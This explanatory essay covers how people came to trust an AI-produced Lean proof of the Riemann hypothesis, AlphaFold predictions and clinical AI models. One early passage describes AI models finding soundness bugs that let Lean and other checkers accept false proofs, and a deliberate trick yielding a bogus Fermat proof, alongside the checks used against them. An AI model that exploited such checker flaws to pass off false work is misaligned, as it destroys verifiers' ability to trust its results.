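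Faulty checkers were a serious concern in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding bugs in them. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving the bug report. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that one false proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove a falsehood, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. Nanoda accepted one of these false proofs as well.

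Checkers can therefore share errors, as specialists with the same training do, so agreement between five of them is weaker evidence than if they were fully independent. Con-leche was useful here because it comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) explains that this proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the software that translates the checker into computer instructions. Con-ron reduces the remaining risk because it relies on different translation software, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

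Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency, under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. An AI model therefore produced both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the programs that certified it. Con-leche's guarantee also depends partly on Lean's official kernel, which checked the consistency proof. This is less worrying because nanoda and lean4lean, which do not rely on con-leche, also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

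The axioms could also be at fault. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than standard set theory, because it matches set theory plus the assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements in a broad class that includes the Riemann hypothesis. A contradiction in the extended theory would undermine much more than this proof.

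Finally, the code could have been malicious. Lean files can run programs while they compile, so a dishonest author might try to interfere with the checking. The communities therefore ran the checkers on the exported proof, which contains no executable code. Someone also compiled the files on a system isolated from the network and got the same export.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how someone could deliberately trick Lean. The security company found that one of Lean's text-handling functions gave different answers depending on how Lean ran it. It used this contradiction to build a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. Sutherland compiled Alpöge's files with the same version, but the trick works only if Lean treats the output of compiled code as an extra axiom. A standard command lists every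 axiom that a theorem depends on. Sutherland ran it on Alpöge's main theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

### What remained for human experts

The first test required number theorists, because only someone who knows the subject can confirm that a formal definition of the zeta function is correct. The other tests depended on logicians and programmers, who had written the checkers and could say how far to trust them. Running the checks required much less expertise. Sutherland ran them with the help of an AI coding tool and published instructions that anyone can follow on a computer with about 50 GB of memory.

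The experts now had only to read one short statement and the definitions it relies on, and vouch for the checkers, instead of following a quarter of a million pages. This was possible only because the hypothesis can be stated exactly, unlike a question about the best treatment for a patient.

Accepting a checked proof also differs from relying on an AI's track record. The testers in Ortmann's argument can vouch for a system's accuracy on a class of cases, but a particular answer may still be wrong. A proof checker examines the particular argument, so a proof that passes is no less certain even if Claude was wrong in 99 of its previous 100 attempts.

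For long proofs, this can be more reliable than human refereeing. The day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

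### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians have already faced a proof that referees could not fully check. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998 using extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for about four years. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check all of the calculations and had run out of energy to continue.

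The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway. Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so he led a project called Flyspeck to write a formal proof, which he and his collaborators completed in 2014.

The Kepler referees understood the proof's strategy but could not certify its details. Computers have certified the details of the Riemann hypothesis proof, although nobody fully understands its strategy. For someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, certified details are more useful than an understood strategy, because a single wrong detail can ruin a proof whose strategy looks convincing.

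### AI proofs that experts did follow

Experts have followed several other important mathematical results from AI. The nine mathematicians who verified the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture needed unfamiliar ideas from another field, but the argument was short enough to study and rewrite. Alpöge found a one-page disproof of one form of the conjecture, and *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalises that disproof in Lean.

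The Jacobian conjecture was easier still to settle. According to the conjecture, a map defined by polynomials can be reversed by another such map if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In 2026, an AI model found a counterexample in three dimensions. Specialists could check it without knowing how the AI had found it. They only had to calculate the determinant and show that the map sends two different points to the same place, which makes reversal impossible. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

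In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with *n*, but the AI found a faster method. The refutation came with a Lean proof, but computer scientists could also follow the ideas and posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

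Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by mid-October specialists had managed to follow an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions that AI had already shown that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function are at most 3/8 away from the line where Riemann expected them.

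In these cases experts could understand the argument themselves, either because it was short or because they could find a shorter one. This may eventually happen with the full hypothesis too. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. He put a readable proof about fluid flow first, a rougher one second and Alpöge's proof last. He expected the digestion to take some time, but thought having a human author to talk to would help.

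### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Some philosophers doubt that a proof nobody understands should count as a solution. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) compares OpenAI's solution of a fluid dynamics problem to the answer "42" in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The paper distinguishes two notions of proof. A logical proof is a valid chain of steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use to make further progress. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct a very long logical proof without understanding why the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution must be both valid and intelligible.

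They apply this to Alpöge's proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and add an argument about trust. Mathematicians often rely on each other's theorems, but a proof gives them reasons that do not depend on anyone's word, because in principle they can check it themselves. A mathematician can repeat the check of Alpöge's proof, but only by relying on programs. This is still better than having to take Alpöge's word for it, and the programs are far smaller than the proof and open to inspection.

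One reply is that truth and understanding are separate goods, and that it is worth knowing a theorem is true while waiting to understand why. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes proof as how mathematicians validate discoveries, and welcomes AI's help in finding proofs that people have failed to find. It also rejects the idea that proving theorems is the main purpose of mathematics, so its overall view of the subject is fairly close to De Toffoli and Duede's.

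The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof "secures certainty", so they mainly disagree with the other side about what else mathematicians should want and whether to call a problem solved before they have it. Someone deciding whether to rely on the Riemann hypothesis only needs to know that it is true. With a Lean proof of it, a number theorist whose theorem begins "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" can drop the assumption without knowing why the hypothesis holds.

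Understanding the proof matters more when mathematicians want to extend it. Alpöge also proved the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Mathematicians expect the same pattern in much broader families of L-functions. To find out whether the proof extends to them, people will probably have to understand how it works, or ask an AI and face the same situation again.

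A readable paper from the AI might not provide this understanding. Torres describes research by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's fluid dynamics result did not match the written one. When this happens, the checker has verified the formal proof, but readers may be studying a different argument that nobody has verified.

In his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) explains why the separation is new. Solving a hard problem used to produce new techniques, train students and bring researchers together, so mathematicians could treat the number of solved problems as a rough measure of everything else they valued. AI can raise this number without producing the other benefits. Tao therefore divides the work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and incorporating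 it into the field's standard theory. If AI speeds up the first two, proofs will pile up at the later stages, which depend on scarce expert attention.

AI could also help explain proofs, but Tao warns that a proof can be too smoothly written. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. A polished AI text may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

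In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation" of a result, similar to the credit mathematicians have traditionally received for proving it. This would reward people for working through proofs like Alpöge's even though they were not the first to prove the theorem.

Tao's own standard is stricter than the one the Lean community applied. Three months before Alpöge's release, he wrote that mathematicians should treat a proof as "incomplete" if nobody can explain it properly, even after a computer has verified it. He suggests asking whether authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on their result, and he thinks they should not publish it if they cannot. This is a sensible rule for journals, because it makes authors do some of the work of explanation before they ask others to read the proof. It would be too strict as a rule about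 what to believe, since it would leave mathematicians officially undecided about a theorem they have excellent reason to accept. Alpöge plans to write up the argument and give talks on it, so he may yet pass Tao's test.

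## Accepting predicted protein structures on experimental evidence

Lean could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the proof consists of steps that a program can check. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's structure from its chemical sequence, provides no such steps, and nobody can fully follow how it reaches its predictions. Biologists rely on them anyway because experiments have shown how often they are right.

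### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain usually folds into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. The amino acids share a backbone, but each kind has its own side chain, a group of atoms that sticks out from the backbone. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket lined with side chains, so a chemist may need to know where each one points. AlphaFold predicts the positions of the atoms from the order of the amino acids.

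Measuring the structure of a single protein can take months, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by Google DeepMind staff. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, held about 170,000 structures in 2020, while AlphaFold's database had more than 200 million predictions two years later. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an even larger atlas made with another system, ESMFold2. Experimenters will never measure more than a small fraction of these proteins.

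AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures. It also compares each protein with related proteins in other species, because amino acids that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded chain. Chemists have good reason to think that a protein's sequence determines its shape. But as *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* explains, they know no general principle for deriving the shape from the sequence, and simulations based on the known forces between atoms did much worse than AlphaFold. Specialists therefore cannot check a prediction by deriving the right structure themselves. They can reject chemically impossible structures, such as one with two atoms in the same place, but a possible structure can still be wrong.

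### Testing predictions on unpublished structures

The main test of structure prediction is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet published. Entrants submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. CASP is a strict outcome check because no entrant can look up the answer or adjust a program to fit it.

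The assessors score each prediction from 0 to 100 according to how much of the backbone lies close to its measured position. A prediction that scores above 90 is roughly as accurate as a structure determined by experiment. Programs rarely scored that high before 2020, when AlphaFold 2 did so on most of the proteins in CASP14.

At CASP16 in 2024, 110 research groups made predictions for 101 targets. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best predictions of single proteins had hardly improved since the previous round, probably because they already matched the experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. According to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, the entrants got the overall fold of every target right. An assessor also used the predictions to suggest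 improvements to the experimental structures of three targets.

CASP (2026) ran its 17th round this year and scheduled the results for the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a team from Nankai University and Tianjin's supercomputing centre that came first in several categories. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and chooses among their structures.

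These contests partly answer Zakharova's objection that standard tests cannot establish an AI's reliability on things nobody has measured. CASP entrants predict protein structures before experimenters measure them. However, CASP includes only proteins whose structures experimenters have solved, and the others may be harder to predict.

A different experiment covers some of the others. Chemists can add molecules that link nearby amino acids in a living cell, then identify the linked pairs. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a study of human cells that used this method on proteins without an experimental structure. In AlphaFold's high-confidence models of these proteins, 92% of the links within a single chain joined amino acids that were close enough to be linked. The rate for experimental structures was between 89% and 99%. This is good evidence about the proteins' overall shape, but it cannot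 show whether each side chain is in the right place.

### Comparing predictions with crystals

Most measured structures come from X-ray crystallography, in which a crystal of the protein scatters X-rays. Detectors record the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase, meaning where the wave is in its cycle. Crystallographers need the phases to work out where the atoms are. They can often estimate the phases from a similar structure, but usually only if its atoms are within about 1.5 ångströms (Å) of the right positions on average. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and 1.5 Å is about the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

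Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues took 215 recent structures for which crystallographers had found the phases by extra experiments, probably because no known structure was similar enough to use as a starting model. This made them a hard test of whether AlphaFold's predictions had the right overall shape. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that the predictions worked as starting models for 208 of the structures. The test was easier on detail, because the researchers first removed the low-confidence parts of each prediction, and a starting model can succeed with many small errors.

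In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared 102 of AlphaFold's predictions with density maps, which show where the electrons in a crystal are. The average correlation between prediction and map was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.86 for the models that crystallographers had deposited in the Protein Data Bank. The researchers had made the maps with the help of AlphaFold's predictions but not the deposited models, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold.

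Some of the difference came from predictions that were slightly bent or had whole sections in the wrong position. Correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.67. Outside the low-confidence parts of the predictions, about 20% of the side chains differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the experimental data.

Proteins are flexible, so two crystals of the same protein also differ. The researchers used pairs of such crystals as a baseline. Only 6% of side chains differed substantially between them, and 2% were clearly incompatible. Flexibility therefore explains some of AlphaFold's apparent errors but not most of them. The errors were also no rarer in the places biologists care about most. Of the 733 amino acids that the original publications singled out for discussion, 53 (7%) had an incompatible side chain.

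### The confidence score

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how closely the distances between nearby atoms will match those found by experiment. Part of the network learns to predict this score from proteins with known structures. Terwilliger and colleagues measured how far the predicted backbone was from its position in the deposited model at different levels of confidence.

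| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score is useful because errors become larger and more common as it falls. In DeepMind's own tests, it was about as likely to be too high as too low, and its correlation with the accuracy it estimates was 0.76. But even among the amino acids with the highest scores, one in ten was more than 2 Å out of place. Most errors are small, but a few are so large that the predicted position is useless, whereas an ordinary measuring instrument's errors would cluster around the median.

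The proteins in this study were also easier to predict than many others. About 86% of their amino acids scored above 90, compared with 36% in AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins. Many of the low-scoring human regions probably have no fixed shape to predict. A biologist who quotes AlphaFold's accuracy on crystals should check the scores for the protein they are studying.

### Trusting the method and trusting one prediction

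Suppose a chemist wants to design a drug for a pocket lined with ten side chains. If each has an independent 7% chance of being clearly wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

So a method that gets 93% of side chains acceptably right would still get at least one wrong in about half of such pockets. By the same calculation, if 2% of side chains are incompatible between two crystals of the same protein, about 18% of such pockets would contain at least one incompatible side chain.

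The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a misplaced section of backbone can put several side chains in the wrong place. In the extreme case, where all ten side chains in a pocket are right or wrong together, only 7% of pockets would contain an error, but every side chain in those pockets would be wrong. The average would still be 0.7 errors per pocket, the same as if the errors were independent.

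The confidence score can help the chemist decide how much to worry about misplaced side chains. DeepMind estimated that about 7% of side chains point at least 40 degrees away from the right direction when the score is above 90, and about 30% when it is between 70 and 90. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one among ten side chains would be 52% in the first range and 97% in the second.

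Whether this matters depends on what the prediction is for. Researchers studying a molecular transporter in mycobacteria found a piece of it they could not identify. They searched AlphaFold's database for a protein of the same shape, found one called LucB, and confirmed that it belonged to the transporter by showing that the two stayed together during purification. A few misplaced side chains would have made little difference. But the chemist could spend months designing a drug to fit a pocket that does not exist in that form. Scientists can reasonably trust AlphaFold to find likely shapes without trusting every detail of a pocket it predicts.

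### Newer models, bound drugs and unfamiliar proteins

The crystal comparisons tested AlphaFold 2, which predicted proteins without the drugs and other small molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict a protein and a bound molecule together. For proteins themselves, it was only a modest improvement at CASP16. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found it slightly better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting how proteins fit together, but the advantage disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated many more candidates. AlphaFold 3 did better only on the easier targets.

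CASP16 also included more than 200 complexes of proteins with drug-like molecules, supplied by two pharmaceutical companies. AlphaFold 3's median error for the position of the molecule was just over 1 Å, much lower than that of an older method the organisers ran for comparison. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that chemists choosing which compound to make next would want an error below 1 Å, which only about half of the predictions achieved. Most of these proteins were well-known drug targets with similar structures already in the archive. The organisers cite another study in which accuracy fell sharply for unfamiliar complexes.

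Programs still predicted the structures of antibodies attached to their targets poorly in three of eight cases, probably because the two partners have no shared evolutionary history for a program to use. Programs also did badly on RNA without a similar known structure and on proteins that switch between several shapes.

The confidence scores seem less useful for drugs bound to proteins than for single proteins. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including AlphaFold 3 and successors such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3. Each model made 25 predictions for each protein-molecule pair. The highest-confidence prediction was correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for one chosen at random. In about three-quarters of cases, all 25 predictions were right or all were wrong, so the choice made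 no difference.

Broster and colleagues found that users can better tell which of those two situations applies from agreement among the 25 predictions than from the models' confidence. Given a random correct top prediction and a random incorrect one, the correct one has the higher confidence about 76% of the time and the higher agreement score about 87% of the time. Repeated predictions tend to differ when a model does not strongly favor one structure.

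Like a unanimous panel of experts, predictions that agree can still be wrong. All 25 come from one model with one set of training data, so they may repeat the same mistake. When all 25 predictions lay within 0.5 Å of one another, 93% of them were correct. In one of the paper's examples, AlphaFold 3 gave high confidence to 25 predictions that were all wrong, although the case was more similar to its training data than the two in which it did better.

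Similarity to the training data also makes fair tests hard to design. *zPocket* (2026) points out that existing tests for finding binding pockets are older than the training data of models like AlphaFold 3, so that data may include the answers. The paper introduces a set of pockets with no earlier record and groups them by their similarity to known structures. Researchers can then measure separately how well a model performs on familiar and unfamiliar proteins.

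General-purpose AI models can now predict structures too. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that coding agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases but much worse without it. The agents were barely better than chance at choosing among their own attempts. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that such models depend on remembered biological data. If so, a model's explanation of why a protein folds a certain way may have little to do with how the model produced the structure, and a specialist convinced by it would have learned little about whether the structure was right.

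### Whether an untested prediction is knowledge

Scientists often use AlphaFold's structures without measuring them first. Zakharova argues that this creates a problem for philosophy, because three plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed by experiment is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
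3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

If the first two claims are true, whatever principle AlphaFold uses to predict structures must be scientific knowledge. But no human knows this principle or can extract it from the network, so it is strongly opaque, which contradicts the third claim.

Zakharova keeps the first claim because scientists use predicted structures in much the same way as measured ones. She thinks that calling the predictions something less than knowledge would change only the label. She supports the second claim with the example of black holes. Scientists knew that black holes existed decades before anyone photographed one, because their existence followed from general relativity, a well-tested theory.

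Zakharova therefore rejects the third claim, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as an institution. On Bird's account, something counts as scientific knowledge if it can be stated as a claim, if science has ways of filtering out falsehoods, and if other research can use it. A finding in a library book can remain known to science even if nobody remembers it. She goes further and argues that no human ever needs to have grasped the finding.

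One objection is that people can open the book but cannot read AlphaFold's principle. Zakharova replies that access is only how knowledge usually comes to guide scientific research. AlphaFold's principle guides research through the structures it produces, even though the principle stays hidden.

A more serious difficulty is that her solution assumes AlphaFold has learned a principle, and she acknowledges that it might rely on shortcuts instead. An experiment described by Kovalevskiy and colleagues suggests that it has learned something general about which shapes suit which sequences. Researchers gave AlphaFold various wrong structures for a protein, without information about related proteins, and its confidence ranked the resulting predictions by accuracy almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.925). But AlphaFold still needs related proteins or a similar structure to help it find the right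 shape, and the later models' failures on unfamiliar drug complexes suggest that they rely partly on resemblance to familiar ones. If AlphaFold has not learned a general principle, rejecting the third claim does not help, because the predictions still fail the condition in the second.

The strongest alternative is to weaken the second claim, so that a prediction could also count as knowledge if it came from enough data by a method that reliably filters out errors. Zakharova objects that this only restates AlphaFold's reliability and doesn't explain how the known prediction relates to the unknown principle. That is a gap in our understanding of AlphaFold, but it is less clear why it should prevent the prediction from being knowledge if experiments have shown that predictions of that kind are almost always right.

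The weakened claim also fits the uneven results better. There is a good case for counting a high-confidence fold of an ordinary single protein as knowledge, but not the predicted position of a new drug in an unfamiliar pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues more cautiously call the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses". That description seems right for the chemist with the ten side chains, whether or not it suits AlphaFold's output as a whole.

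### Errors that look plausible

AI systems that generate complex outputs sometimes invent details, an error often called hallucination. For example, AlphaFold 3 can predict an ordered structure for part of a protein that has no fixed shape. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, asks whether such errors make these systems too unreliable for science.

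He accepts that some errors are inevitable. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, so any training set covers almost none of them. But he argues that an error seriously threatens science only if it changes what researchers conclude and they cannot anticipate where it is likely to occur. He calls such an error a "corrosive hallucination". If scientists know that a model is often wrong about a certain kind of region, they can ignore its predictions there.

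Rathkopf identifies two safeguards in AlphaFold. Its training penalises structures that violate known chemistry, for example by placing atoms too close together, and its confidence scores indicate which regions of a prediction are doubtful. He thinks these safeguards make relying on AlphaFold more than "brute inductivism", Duede's term for trusting a system only because it has been right before. He also thinks a prediction from a well-designed system gives scientists some reason to believe it before any experiment confirms it, whereas Duede holds that AI only suggests hypotheses for experiments to justify.

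The chemical constraints are a weaker safeguard than the confidence scores. They eliminate impossible structures, which are the errors a specialist could most easily have spotted. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, only 0.2% of AlphaFold's side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the deposited models. A reviewer who judged the structures by their chemistry might have preferred AlphaFold's, although the deposited models fitted the experimental data much better.

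It can be helpful for a bad prediction to look wrong, because no biologist would then mistake it for a folded protein. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes "barbed wire" regions, which AlphaFold 2 draws as wide, empty loops with impossible angles. A more polished model that drew a tidy spiral in the same place would be more misleading.

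The confidence scores are a better safeguard, but their reliability depends on the task. Rathkopf describes pLDDT partly as a measure of agreement among repeated predictions, though he notes in a footnote that a trained part of the network produces it. The difference matters because Broster and colleagues found that agreement was more informative than trained confidence for bound drugs. By Rathkopf's own standard, a misplaced drug is more dangerous than an equally large error in a low-scoring loop, because users have less warning of it. His argument succeeds for the kinds of prediction where someone has tested how well the scores warn of errors.

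### What structural biologists contribute

Structural biologists no longer add much by adjusting predictions of single proteins. An automatic server scored highest in that category at CASP16, whereas for much of the contest's history entrants who intervened by hand had done better. When the organisers supplied about 8,000 AlphaFold 2 models of each target, AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores were a more reliable way to pick out a good one than the independent methods that other groups had built.

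Experts matter more in designing the tests. They have to find proteins whose structures are not yet public, decide how close a prediction must be to count as correct, and work out whether a disagreement comes from an error in the prediction or in the experiment. The same model could look much better under the 2 Å standard in Broster and colleagues' study than under the 1 Å standard suggested for medicinal chemists. Choosing between these standards requires knowing what chemists do with a structure, but not how AlphaFold produced it.

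Specialists can then use the tests to mark the system's validated domain. For AlphaFold, ordinary single proteins are well inside this domain, while drugs in unfamiliar pockets are near or beyond its edge. For contacts between two proteins, *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's scores into the probability that a prediction meets a set standard. A biologist can act on this probability more easily than on a raw score, but it may be wrong for proteins unlike those used to calculate it.

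AlphaFold's predictions can also be accurate in regions where its confidence scores are low. Williams and colleagues found low-scoring regions that were packed together like real proteins, and some closely matched experimental structures. They wrote a program to separate such regions from the barbed wire, but recommend that a person examine the difficult cases. A specialist can do this from knowledge of what folded proteins look like, without understanding AlphaFold.

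Finally, specialists decide which predictions need an experiment. Measuring every structure would defeat the purpose of predicting them, so it makes most sense to test those where an error is fairly likely and would have serious consequences. A simple experiment on the important detail may be enough. For example, AlphaFold predicted that two parts of a protein called midnolin close around a strand in the proteins it helps destroy. When researchers altered or removed that strand in several of these proteins, midnolin no longer bound to them. This supported the predicted mechanism without a full measurement of the structure.

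Future tests may be harder to keep independent. Crystallographers now often start from an AlphaFold prediction, so the structure they publish could retain some of its errors, and a later model could then score well by repeating them. The raw X-ray data still limit this problem, as Terwilliger and colleagues showed when their maps contradicted the predictions they had started from. But a crystallographer has to notice the contradiction and correct the structure before others use it to test the next model.

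## Accepting diagnoses that no clinician can explain

Doctors, like the biologists who use AlphaFold, rely on things they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue that medicine should judge opaque AI as it judges treatments, by testing whether it works.

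London also points out that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and retinol, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were developing lung cancer and dying than in the control group. London thinks that when doctors understand so little of how diseases work, a plausible explanation is worse evidence than a good test. He calls it "a lethal prejudice" to always prefer simpler models even when they are less accurate.

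A well-known example seems to count against London. Rich Caruana and colleagues had a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different question.

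This is right, but an accuracy test on the hospital's records would not have revealed the danger, because the network was accurate on those records. The researchers noticed the problem because a simpler model, trained on the same data, had learned the same rule in a form people could read.

### Drug trials and accuracy tests

A new drug usually has to pass a randomised trial, which compares outcomes for patients who receive it with outcomes for similar patients who do not. A developer can measure a model's accuracy without treating anyone, by running it on stored records and counting how often it matches the recorded diagnosis. A high score does not show that patients would do better if doctors used the model.

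The score may not even hold at another hospital. A drug is chemically the same everywhere, but a model's input depends on local scanners, record-keeping and testing habits. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could identify an X-ray's institution almost perfectly, so it could do well partly by recognising the hospital instead of the disease, a shortcut that would be useless anywhere else.

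A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse in use than its developer had reported. Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, had said the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on about 38,000 hospital stays, in which the model did so 63% of the time. At the threshold they examined, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

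Drugs can also work less well in ordinary patients than in trial volunteers. But a bad reaction to a drug often causes symptoms that a doctor can see, while a model that is no longer accurate still returns a plausible number.

London's own conditions deal with much of this. He wants developers to test a model on data from several settings, compare it with usual care in trials that follow patients, and keep auditing it after hospitals adopt it. Hospitals have not always waited for such evidence. *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, an article in Undark, reports that Massachusetts General Hospital was already running all of its 50,000 yearly screening mammograms through a deep learning model and giving radiologists the results. The full results of the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening appeared only in 2026.

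### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

The trial, called MASAI, took place in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* explains that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

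The main measure in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) was the number of interval cancers, defined as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. This is a good check on outcomes because these cancers come to light however the AI or the radiologists read the mammogram.

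| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) and other press reports described a 12% reduction in later cancer diagnoses. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76, a difference of only 11 cancers, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI did not make the rate more than 20% worse, and they succeeded.

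The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031, according to the clinical reference service epocrates), but it is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. More encouragingly, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the women screened with AI were less likely to be diagnosed with an aggressive or advanced cancer in those two years.

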